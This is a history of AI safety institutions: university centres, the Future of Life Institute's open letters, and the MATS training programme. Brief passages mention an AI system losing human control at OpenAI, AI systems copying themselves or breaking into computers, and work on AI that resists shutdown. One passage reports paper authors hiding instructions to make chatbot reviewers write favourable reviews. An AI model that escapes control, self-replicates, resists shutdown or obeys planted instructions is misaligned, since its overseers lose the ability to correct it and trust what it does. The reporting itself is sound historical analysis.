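The university posts ought to be the best evidence of credibility, because the departments had no stake in the centre's success. Of the three, Hadfield-Menell's post at MIT is the strongest evidence, since he had written his thesis on aligning AI with what people want. The posts held by Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, and Jaime Fernández Fisac, at Princeton, are weaker evidence because both work on robots that interact safely with people, which engineering departments wanted anyway. Sadigh also finished her doctorate only a year after the centre opened.

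A research centre can help people who already care about AI safety move into the field. Rohin Shah began his doctorate on software that writes programs and joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that safe AI was important. The centre gave him supervisors and colleagues in his new field without his having to leave Berkeley, and he later joined DeepMind's safety team. Steven Wang became interested in AI safety through outreach, in the form of the 80,000 Hours career guide, before the centre employed him as a research engineer.

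### Russell's public work

Russell published *Human Compatible*, a book on AI risk for general readers, in October 2019. Open Philanthropy paid a publicity firm $17,000 to promote it, and by the end of 2021 Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Turkish and Ukrainian translations had come out. He also worked his new approach into a revised edition of the textbook. The new edition probably reached fewer people than the publicity for *Human Compatible*, but its readers were the students most likely to build AI, and they would read it whether or not they worried about the risks.

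In 2021 Stuart Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, a series that began in 1948. He spoke in London, Manchester, Edinburgh and Newcastle, and BBC Radio 4 and the World Service broadcast the four lectures that December. Russell put the audience in the tens of millions. Even if he overestimated, it was far larger than the 1,000 or so people who came to a Singularity Summit, and the BBC chose him without prompting from a conference organiser. His standing clearly mattered, since earlier lecturers included Bertrand Russell and Robert Oppenheimer.

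Media demand for Russell rose sharply after ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022. Of the 37 articles and interviews he lists from spring 2022 to May 2023, only five are from before its release, and 23 date from 30 March 2023 or later, just after he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. His standing helps explain why journalists called him rather than someone else, but it had been much the same a year earlier, when far fewer called.

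Officials also sought out Russell. In the first five months of 2023, he attended a Foreign Office consultation on existential risk from AI, a meeting at 10 Downing Street, and meetings with the staff of three US senators, Chuck Schumer, Martin Heinrich and Richard Blumenthal. That July he testified to the Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, alongside the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He asked for a regulator that could take a system off the market for prohibited behaviour, such as copying itself or breaking into other computers, but Congress did not create one.

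The centre's most specific claim of policy influence is that Russell was "instrumental" in getting recommender systems, which choose what people see online, classed as high-risk in the European Union's AI Act. He made that claim in May 2023, when the law was still a draft. The final version, adopted in 2024, does not list social media recommenders as high-risk.

A colleague, Jonathan Stray, had a smaller effect that is easier to trace. He co-wrote a brief on social media algorithms for a US Supreme Court case, and the brief came up in the oral arguments. Both examples concern existing harms, which may be easier to legislate about than human extinction.

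### The Global Priorities Institute

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford was in the same philosophy faculty as Bostrom's institute but operated much more like an ordinary academic department. Its first director was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. Its researchers studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics and later also psychology, and AI risk was one of many subjects they covered.

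The institute had a strong academic record. Its staff published in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, and affiliated economists published in the *American Economic Review*. It ran 20 workshops and placed economics trainees at universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago. It also allowed dissent. One of its philosophers, Thornley, published on how to design an AI that does not resist being switched off, while another, Thorstad, published "Against the Singularity Hypothesis". The faculty let the institute keep hiring after stopping Bostrom from hiring.

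Even so, the Global Priorities Institute confirms that it closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after its neighbour. Its account of its history gives no reason, and Oxford has not given one either.

Greaves stepped down in 2022. Her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from a post in Toronto to run the institute. She later resigned for personal reasons, and an acting director took over. Vivalt said at the time that money was harder to get than before, but warned against reading too much into gaps between grants. After its support in February 2023, Open Philanthropy had given two grants totalling £2,395,000 for running costs, and it was not the only funder.

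Vivalt also said that most global priorities research was by then happening at other universities, which she took as a sign that the field had matured. An institute founded to start a field might reasonably close at that point. The lack of a permanent director and reduced funding may also have led to the closure, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered most.

### What helps a centre last

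By contrast, the Berkeley centre was still active in 2026. The five-year term of its largest grant ended around the start of the year. In June it held its tenth annual workshop, to which it planned to invite about 250 people, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). The table compares the Berkeley centre with the others.

| Centre | Host | Founders | Main funding | Outcome |
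|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Philosophy, Oxford | A postdoctoral fellow | Open Philanthropy from 2017 | Closed in 2024 |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, 2012 | Humanities, Cambridge | Two eminent professors and a donor | Tallinn, then research charities | Joined a larger institute in 2023 |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 2016 | Humanities, Cambridge | A senior professor and colleagues | Leverhulme Trust | Joined the same institute in 2023 |
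| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016 | Computer science, Berkeley | A senior professor | Open Philanthropy | Active in 2026 |
| Global Priorities Institute, 2018 | Philosophy, Oxford | A senior philosopher | Open Philanthropy and others | Closed in 2025 |

These cases give only weak support to the idea that having many funders protects a research centre. Berkeley relied heavily on one foundation and survived, while Bostrom's institute closed after years in which it could not spend the money it had. Cambridge's broader funding may have helped, and a shortage of money may have hurt the Global Priorities Institute. A centre with a single generous funder is still at risk if that funder changes its mind.

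A founder's rank seems to help most at the start. It brought the Cambridge centre publicity and the Berkeley centre its first grant, but it did not keep the Global Priorities Institute open after Greaves stepped down. Russell has been at Berkeley throughout, so nobody knows how his centre would do without him.

Permanent posts and teaching are a more plausible explanation. Berkeley's professors would keep their jobs if the centre lost its grants, and its doctoral students apply through the university's ordinary admissions, so closing the centre would save the department little. Bostrom's researchers mostly had short contracts, so Oxford could end his institute by not renewing them. A computer science department also has less reason to find such a centre strange, since the centre's researchers publish at the same conferences as the rest of the department.

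These conclusions rest on five centres at three universities, and both closures happened in one Oxford faculty. Something specific to that faculty could explain the closures just as well as a general rule about posts, teaching or subject. The comparison also leaves out professors who tried to start a centre but never raised the money.

Berkeley will eventually provide a better test of whether a department wants a centre without its founder. Russell received his doctorate in 1986, so his department will probably have to make that decision before long.

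## The Future of Life Institute and open letters signed by scientists

The Future of Life Institute asked scientists to sign short public statements, whereas Rees and Russell lent their reputations to university centres. The institute collected the first signatures before any publicity, then showed the list of names to the press. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, founded the institute in 2014 with Tallinn, Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Volunteers still did all its work in 2015.

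### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the institute brought about 80 people to San Juan, Puerto Rico, for a four-day conference on the future of AI. Tallinn and the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped fund and organise it. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included DeepMind's three founders, the two researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook, and the president of the field's main international conference. Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended but were not on the committee. An AI researcher deciding whether to go would therefore have seen the names of colleagues rather than people many in the field regarded as outsiders.

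The programme was cautious too. The organisers held separate sessions on jobs, law and the prospects for human-level AI. They left most questions about what a superhuman machine might do until a session on the last evening, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Musk and Tallinn spoke at that session, and Yudkowsky joined the panel.

The organisers of the "Future of AI" conference kept journalists out so that people would speak candidly, and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. They did not make the conference public until it was over, according to *Slides online from "The Future of AI"*, a LessWrong post. Tegmark's group talked to scientists first and had a text for them to sign before newspapers heard about the conference, whereas Drexler had published a popular book about nanotechnology and faced chemists' objections afterwards.

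The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was mild. The signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", attached a list of topics, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask anyone to stop doing anything.

More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the open letter by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Russell, Norvig, the DeepMind founders, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, also signed. When a magazine for AI researchers printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the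 editor counted nearly 7,000 names. The total eventually passed 11,000. The early names are better evidence of the letter's credibility than this later count, which mostly measures its reach because anyone could sign.

In *2015*, a review of the year written for the institute, Conn (2015) reported that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed the letter by the end. The change was probably smaller than this suggests, since Russell already took the subject seriously and Hassabis had spoken at Bostrom's conference four years earlier. Even so, leading researchers were willing to appear on the same list as Yudkowsky, which the Singularity Institute had rarely achieved in its years of outreach. But the letter was mild, and signing it did not mean that a researcher feared a catastrophe. LeCun later became one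 of the best-known sceptics about extinction from AI.

### Elon Musk's donation and the 2015 grants

After the conference, Musk announced a $10 million donation to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. The donation was more than five times what MIRI and Bostrom's institute together spent on AI risk in 2014.

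If Musk meant this literally, he donated because scientists had signed the letter. But he had praised *Superintelligence* the year before, and CSER (2015) described him as one of its advisers, so he already knew the subject. The letter may have had more effect on when he gave and whom he wanted to fund than on whether he gave.

Nearly 300 applicants competed for the first round of grants. In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Musk's donation covered $6 million of this. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 because it thought the institute would otherwise have to reject good proposals.

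The Future of Life Institute later became famous for campaigning, but it began by funding university research. Its grant winners included leading AI researchers. Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers, received money to study how a system can notice situations its designers did not foresee, and Manuela Veloso, a former president, to work on robots that explain their decisions. A MIRI researcher also won a grant, and the institute recommended $1.5 million for a research centre under Bostrom. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) described a £1 million grant to be shared with the Cambridge centre.

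Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) called the institute's grant round the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. The foundation thought the projects it paid for were very unlikely to have been funded in this round without its money. It also thought some would probably have found money elsewhere, so its contribution added less research than the list of winners suggests. It mainly hoped to draw good academics into the field and not put them off.

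Open Philanthropy also had complaints. The institute had given it too high an estimate of how many first-round proposals were very strong. Some applicants did not know what kinds of research were eligible. The organisers advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 had a better chance, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets were part of the reason for these withdrawals and for the small number of projects on deep learning, the neural-network method later used for ChatGPT.

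Grants also change how academics describe their work. Someone who already studies explanations for robots can call that work AI safety when a donor will fund it under that name. The label may still help the field, since students and colleagues see respected people using it, but it does not show that the recipients had come to believe in a risk of human extinction.

The institute made its first big demand the same month it announced the grants, in a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By Conn's count, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and 17,000 others signed it. Russell and a colleague presented the letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Asking for a ban on weapons was easier than asking for limits on AI research, because most of the signatories did not make weapons.

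### The call for a six-month pause

On 22 March 2023, as companies rushed to match ChatGPT, the institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. A pause would have cost the companies a great deal. The letter described "an out-of-control race", whereas Aguirre remembered the mood in Puerto Rico as positive and collegial, according to *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question*.

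In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff wrote that they thought the leading companies might prefer to pause but feared falling behind, so a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure on each. More research, as requested in 2015, would not have solved that problem. The staff wrote the letter after consulting Russell, Bengio and the heads of several nonprofits, and most of the signatories had no part in writing it.

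More than 1,800 people had signed the *Pause Giant AI Experiments* letter by 31 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, and more than 30,000 had signed within a year. University researchers contributed to the heavy press coverage. CSER's *Response to Pause Giant AI Experiments* lists interviews its staff gave to the BBC and others, including one in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh explained why he had signed.

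But some of the names on the letter were false. The institute said that someone had shared the letter on social media before it was ready, and that others had then maliciously added people who had not signed. It improved its checks and promised that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it was unclear how carefully it had checked the thousands below them. False names could do more harm to this letter than to an ordinary petition, because the institute was asking people to take it seriously based on who had signed it.

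Some researchers whose work the letter cited also objected. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She said the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefited the institute's supporters and ignored harms AI was already causing. Her co-author Emily Bender called some of its claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut pointed out that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to worsen dangers such as nuclear war.

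Tegmark replied that a citation showed only that a researcher supported the sentence citing them, not the whole letter. He also denied that the campaign was meant to help Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, slow down a competitor. He said Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The institute suggested comparing systems with GPT-4 by the amount of computation used to train them, which most researchers accept as a rough guide to a system's power.

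In April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the AI Act, cited the letter in a public statement. They disagreed with some of its "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised to add rules to the Act for foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems such as GPT-4, and asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to call a world summit.

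The final law included rules for general-purpose models, and Britain held a summit that November. This is a better record than most campaigns have, since the law's drafters wrote that they had taken note of the letter. But they also cited the sudden spread of powerful AI as a reason for acting, and the letter was itself a response to that spread, so they might have written similar rules without the letter.

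No laboratory paused. In *The Pause Letter*, Aguirre (2024) admitted a year later that "if anything they have sped up", though he pointed to new regulation in Europe and the United States. Soon after the letter was published, the institute's staff wrote that their central hope was for the companies to pause and coordinate. In April 2023 China Daily (2023) quoted Tegmark as saying that a key goal was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". The letter failed to achieve the first goal and did much better on the second. A campaigner can reasonably want both, but missing the harder goal is not a reason to judge the campaign by the easier one instead.

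### One sentence about extinction

Dan Hendrycks, whose work the pause letter also cited, had defended the letter to Reuters. He directed the Center for AI Safety, a California nonprofit, which published a 22-word statement on 30 May 2023 that, unlike the letter, made no demand. The signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

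In its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It kept the statement short to open up discussion and create common knowledge, so that experts who were privately worried would know that others were worried too, and know that the others knew it.

The short text also gave people little to disagree with. Mitchell had objected to the pause letter's undefined threshold, and other critics had objected to its claims about present-day AI, but the new sentence contained neither. The heads of the companies that had not paused could also sign it. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a chronology and essay on the EA Forum, lists Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, along with Hinton and Bengio. Hinton had left Google earlier that month to speak about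 the dangers.

The signatories gave the statement unusual credibility because they had either invented the technology or were selling it. The statement won their support by leaving out the pause letter's demand. Signing it meant only agreeing that something should be a priority, which did not commit the companies to changing any product.

The statement's brevity also helped with politicians. In her *2023 State of the Union Address* that September, von der Leyen (2023) quoted the full sentence to the European Parliament and attributed it to hundreds of developers, academics and experts. She then proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the one that reports to governments on climate change. The statement clearly affected what the Commission's president said, and perhaps what she proposed.

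But in the same speech she promised AI start-ups access to Europe's supercomputers to train their models. A warning that makes no demand lets each politician decide how to respond. The institute's March letter would have been harder to combine with such an offer, although the start-ups were unlikely to train anything larger than GPT-4.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a demand, almost as short as the extinction statement, for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which it defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. It had no time limit, unlike the six-month pause requested in the pause letter.

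The text did not make clear how strict a ban this was. Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". Both could sign because the text did not specify who would decide whether scientists agreed, or how much public support was enough. A government would have to settle both questions before it could turn the sentence into law.

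AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories when the letter was launched. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's website later showed 134,015.

Hinton, Bengio and five Nobel laureates signed, but this time so did Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, a papal adviser, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The institute's announcement named no head of a leading AI company among the signatories.

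Reporters emphasized the unlikely mix of signatories. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Prince Harry before Hinton. The Future of Life Institute listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CBS and the *Guardian*, among others. A list that includes Bannon and Rice may persuade politicians that they can support limits on AI without siding with their opponents. But it gives them little evidence about the science, and the 2015 signatures were valuable because they provided such evidence.

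The institute also released a poll of Americans, which Hardin (2026) reported in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In the poll, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted robust regulation. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but not supporting the status quo is a much weaker position than opposing a race. The 64 per cent majority is closer to what the statement asked for.

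In September 2026, several world leaders called at the United Nations for restraint in the race towards superintelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions. The leaders' aims resembled those of the signed statement, but this does not show that the statement influenced them. That summer, the institute's newsletter had reported an incident at OpenAI in which people lost control of an AI system, and such events may also have alarmed the leaders.

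### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Mitchell's complaint about the pause letter became the main objection to all these statements. Critics argued that public attention is limited, so each headline about extinction takes the place of one about biased algorithms, fake images or lost jobs. In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week after the editorial, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought claims of existential risk sounded more like religion than research.

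*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought a catastrophe less likely than those problems but would not rule it out. The article adds that warnings from rich countries can draw even more investment into AI while people in poorer countries bear the burden.

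The Future of Life Institute replied that the two kinds of risk were "not mutually exclusive". It said it was deeply concerned about discrimination and misinformation, and had supported the EU's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI. Tegmark had made a distraction argument himself in 2015, when he said the killer robots of the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real issues with future AI.

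In 2024, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes how some participants read five news items about AI destroying humanity, others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines to sound like the *New York Times*. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

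The extinction stories raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment, which had 3,000 American participants, and by 0.25 in the third, which had 4,800. In the first experiment, they also raised ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points, which is evidence against the idea that stories about extinction crowd out worry about present harms.

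The second experiment, with 1,500 people each from Britain and the United States, had one contrary result. Readers of the extinction stories rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi were testing many hypotheses, which makes some striking results likely by chance, and after they corrected for this the drop was just short of statistically significant. They looked for it again in the larger third experiment and found a rise of 0.11 points, small enough to be due to chance. Whatever they had read, people in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than extinction, and AI as more capable of causing them.

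These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms, but much weaker evidence about the effects of years of such headlines, or about institutions. One person can become more worried about both bias and extinction, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on extinction cannot spend it on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the findings leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Answering that would require tracking how committees and funders spent their time and money.

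Another version of the objection is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and worsens present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. ChatGPT came out four months before the pause letter, which fits this explanation. The paper concedes that technology executives could cause a distraction by fighting regulation while promising to regulate themselves.

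People may also believe the warnings and do nothing. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action. They think this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and cannot connect the end of humanity to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which later joined a campaign that took roughly this approach.

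### The institute's work in 2026

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters included an institute of the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a teachers' union, Christian groups and the Progressive Democrats of America. These membership organisations took the role that individual scientists had played in 2015. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presented the declaration as a set of principles for a growing movement against Silicon Valley's overreach. In February 2026 the institute had also started a multimillion-dollar advertising and lobbying campaign called Protect What's Human.

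The Future of Life Institute's clearest official success that spring came when Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on protecting families from dangerous AI companion apps. According to the institute, they would together produce training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. The governor's order names the institute, and most claims of policy influence lack that kind of link. However, the order concerned a present harm and had little to do with human extinction.

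The institute also returned to autonomous weapons, the subject of its July 2015 letter. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and the International Committee of the Red Cross, where ministers called for talks on a binding treaty on such weapons to begin that November.

The Future of Life Institute still uses experts for its AI Safety Index, in which independent specialists grade AI companies on safety and security. It published grades for nine companies in July 2026. A regulator may find these grades more useful than a general warning signed by the same scientists, because they are about particular companies and come out regularly. The idea of slowing down also has support inside the industry. The institute reported in its August newsletter that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked for the option of a slowdown.

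By the autumn the institute had a litigation hub and had filed a brief in the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI. It had also held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington and visited Pope Leo XIV, who had published an encyclical about AI that spring.

The Center for AI Safety has moved in the same direction. It plans to deliver a petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels whose signatories call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The petition's website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, promotes it with the faces of online video creators who have more than 300 million subscribers between them. The petition's text refers to the scientists only as "a chorus of experts".

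## AI safety research outside the universities

The open letters drew on the standing of professors, but by 2025 many full-time AI risk researchers did not work at a university. AI companies and nonprofits were doing a growing share of the research, according to Transformer. In 2014, MIRI and Bostrom's institute together did nearly all of it. A decade later, a researcher could train, win grants, publish and find a job entirely within institutions that people worried about AI had built.

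### Why researchers left academia

Computing power was one reason AI safety research was done outside the universities. In the late 2010s, a university laboratory could still train a language model on a few specialised chips, but training a leading model now costs more than any department can afford. Adam Gleave, who founded the nonprofit FAR.AI, told the publication Transformer, "Computer science in academia is not structured to support that."

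Researchers also wanted access to the newest models, which companies keep closed. David Krueger, the Montreal professor, said many of them feel they have to join a company to study such systems. This belief is partly mistaken, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do, but it makes university work feel less relevant.

Pay and slow publication added to the problem. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described how someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel: "We can't be standing around writing." The quality of peer review was falling too. Reviewing is hard, unpaid and obligatory, and some overworked academics now leave it to ChatGPT. The organisers of ICML, a major machine learning conference, have condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to make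 a chatbot write a favourable review.

Companies could offer money and models, but they controlled what their staff published. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers before release. Most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look, not whether it was right. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research tried to work as fast as companies but without commercial interests. They depended on donors who worried about AI, because US federal agencies had little interest in alignment research, which tries to make AI act according to human values.

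### How a newcomer gets in

Most newcomers start by reading. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Ord's *The Precipice* and the philosopher William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* had become the field's canon. A reader might then join a student group, take an online course, discuss the ideas on LessWrong, and look for jobs on the 80,000 Hours website.

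The next step is often a training programme. The best known is MATS, a nonprofit that pairs early-career researchers with mentors. Applications rose about twentyfold in the three years to late 2025, according to Transformer. For summer 2026, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers, an acceptance rate of 5 to 6 per cent.

MATS used a language model to reject clearly unsuitable applicants and grade the rest against written criteria. The top 600 or so then applied to individual mentors, who ranked them. For experimental research, half of an applicant's score was for research skills, 35 per cent for technical ability and 15 per cent for soft skills. If an applicant's experience was far from the mentors' subjects, MATS counted only 60 per cent of the mark for research skills, so someone who scored 80 out of 100 on everything would end up with 64. This rule favours people whose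 work already resembles that of their mentors, although MATS advertises for talent that "traditional pipelines might overlook".

In autumn 2026, MATS fellows spent ten weeks in Berkeley or London. They received $5,000 a month, another $8,000 a month for computing, and free housing, meals and travel. MATS says more than 80 per cent of its fellows receive an extension of six to twelve months, with a higher stipend.

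After MATS, fellows look for a grant or a job, or start an organisation. By spring 2026 MATS had 527 alumni, and 80 per cent of those who had finished before 2025 worked in AI safety or security. About 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, according to MATS. MATS has trained far more people than the Berkeley centre, though a doctorate takes years and teaches much more.

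The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of what MATS itself achieved, because MATS chooses people who already want to work in AI safety, and the best of them would probably have found such jobs anyway. Nearly 500 people reached the last stage of the summer 2026 selection without getting an offer. MATS could track the careers of those who narrowly missed out and compare them with those of its fellows.

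In late 2025 MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 replied. Thirty-two mentioned research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS thinks successful alumni were more likely to reply. Even so, the answers suggest that MATS partly does a university's job of certifying people. But the employers who value this credential are mostly inside the field, and a government official may never have heard of MATS.

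### A small circle of donors and employers

Coefficient Giving put more than $205 million into groups "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025, according to Transformer. That is only part of the foundation's AI spending, and some of it went to universities. A close-knit group of donors linked to effective altruism also pays for much of the training, including MATS and ARENA, two programmes for alignment researchers.

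The history of METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, shows close connections between AI companies, safety organisations, funders and government. Its founder and several of its researchers came from the companies whose models it tests, and it also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving.

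Transformer's sources said that people generally handled these ties in good faith. The field was tiny for a decade, so its few experts were bound to know one another. But an official who consults a tester, a funder and a company researcher may think three independent people agree when all three have worked together for years.

### The study of the field's culture

Ahmed, a social scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, had met people from this community as a graduate student at Berkeley. Ahmed and four colleagues started to study the community in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund began giving it large sums. They looked first at whom the fund supported and at the career advice on 80,000 Hours. Their paper appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, members of the team also ran a separate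 project on how alignment researchers work.

The *First Monday* paper describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. The community develops and spreads its ideas through online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

These activities can easily support one another. A student might read on a careers website that AI risk is a neglected problem, then see a forecast that makes it look urgent. The student enters a prize competition, posts the result on a forum, and gets comments from people who chose their own careers in much the same way. Each person may be thinking carefully, but hardly anyone starts out doubtful. Ahmed and colleagues' main criticism is that the community's moral convictions and its claims to knowledge have fused, so outsiders need to understand its culture before they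 can evaluate those claims.

On the podcast, Ahmed argued more bluntly that the community defined AI safety so loosely that it was hard to point to anything that had made a system safer. Ahmed said people posted research on forums without peer review, and others quickly built on it because the subject felt so urgent. Ahmed also said journalists never asked the field's leading figures what society stood to lose if they were wrong. But Ahmed described most of the people interviewed as very earnest, and said that not all of them were effective altruists.

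In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed also complained that forum users had advised one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism. Some computer science professors had used FTX money to get out of teaching for a term and had thought of it as just another grant.

The study's search started with FTX's grants and 80,000 Hours, so it would mostly find people connected to effective altruism and can't show how much of AI safety research they account for. The paper's summary also doesn't mention a comparison with another field in its early years. Bioethics, for example, also had its own centres, donors and textbook, and few people now think this discredits it.

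The paper itself also had an unusual peer review. It appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work. The editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had often objected that the papers were too negative about the computing community or too general. The editors may have been right that ordinary reviewers were protecting their own field, but Ahmed's group criticised AI safety for having friendly reviewers.

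### Forums and peer review

In 2023 Krueger wrote on LessWrong about the reasons AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues. Some said, "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others said that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

The first reason holds only if nobody outside the group needs persuading or could find a mistake in its work. The second becomes a bigger obstacle over time, because people who never submit papers do not learn how to write them. The third is the most understandable, since conference papers take months and the field's employers and donors do not require them.

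LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, offer quick, detailed and good-natured discussion that is rare at conferences. However, writers must earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. LessWrong has also hosted posts on subjects such as techno-eugenics. According to Krueger, some established academics conclude from the site that its users are very confident despite knowing very little.

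Personal acquaintance also affects hiring. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to consider someone familiar than to vet a stranger. This makes sense for a small group in a hurry, but if every group does it, a capable stranger has little chance of being hired anywhere.

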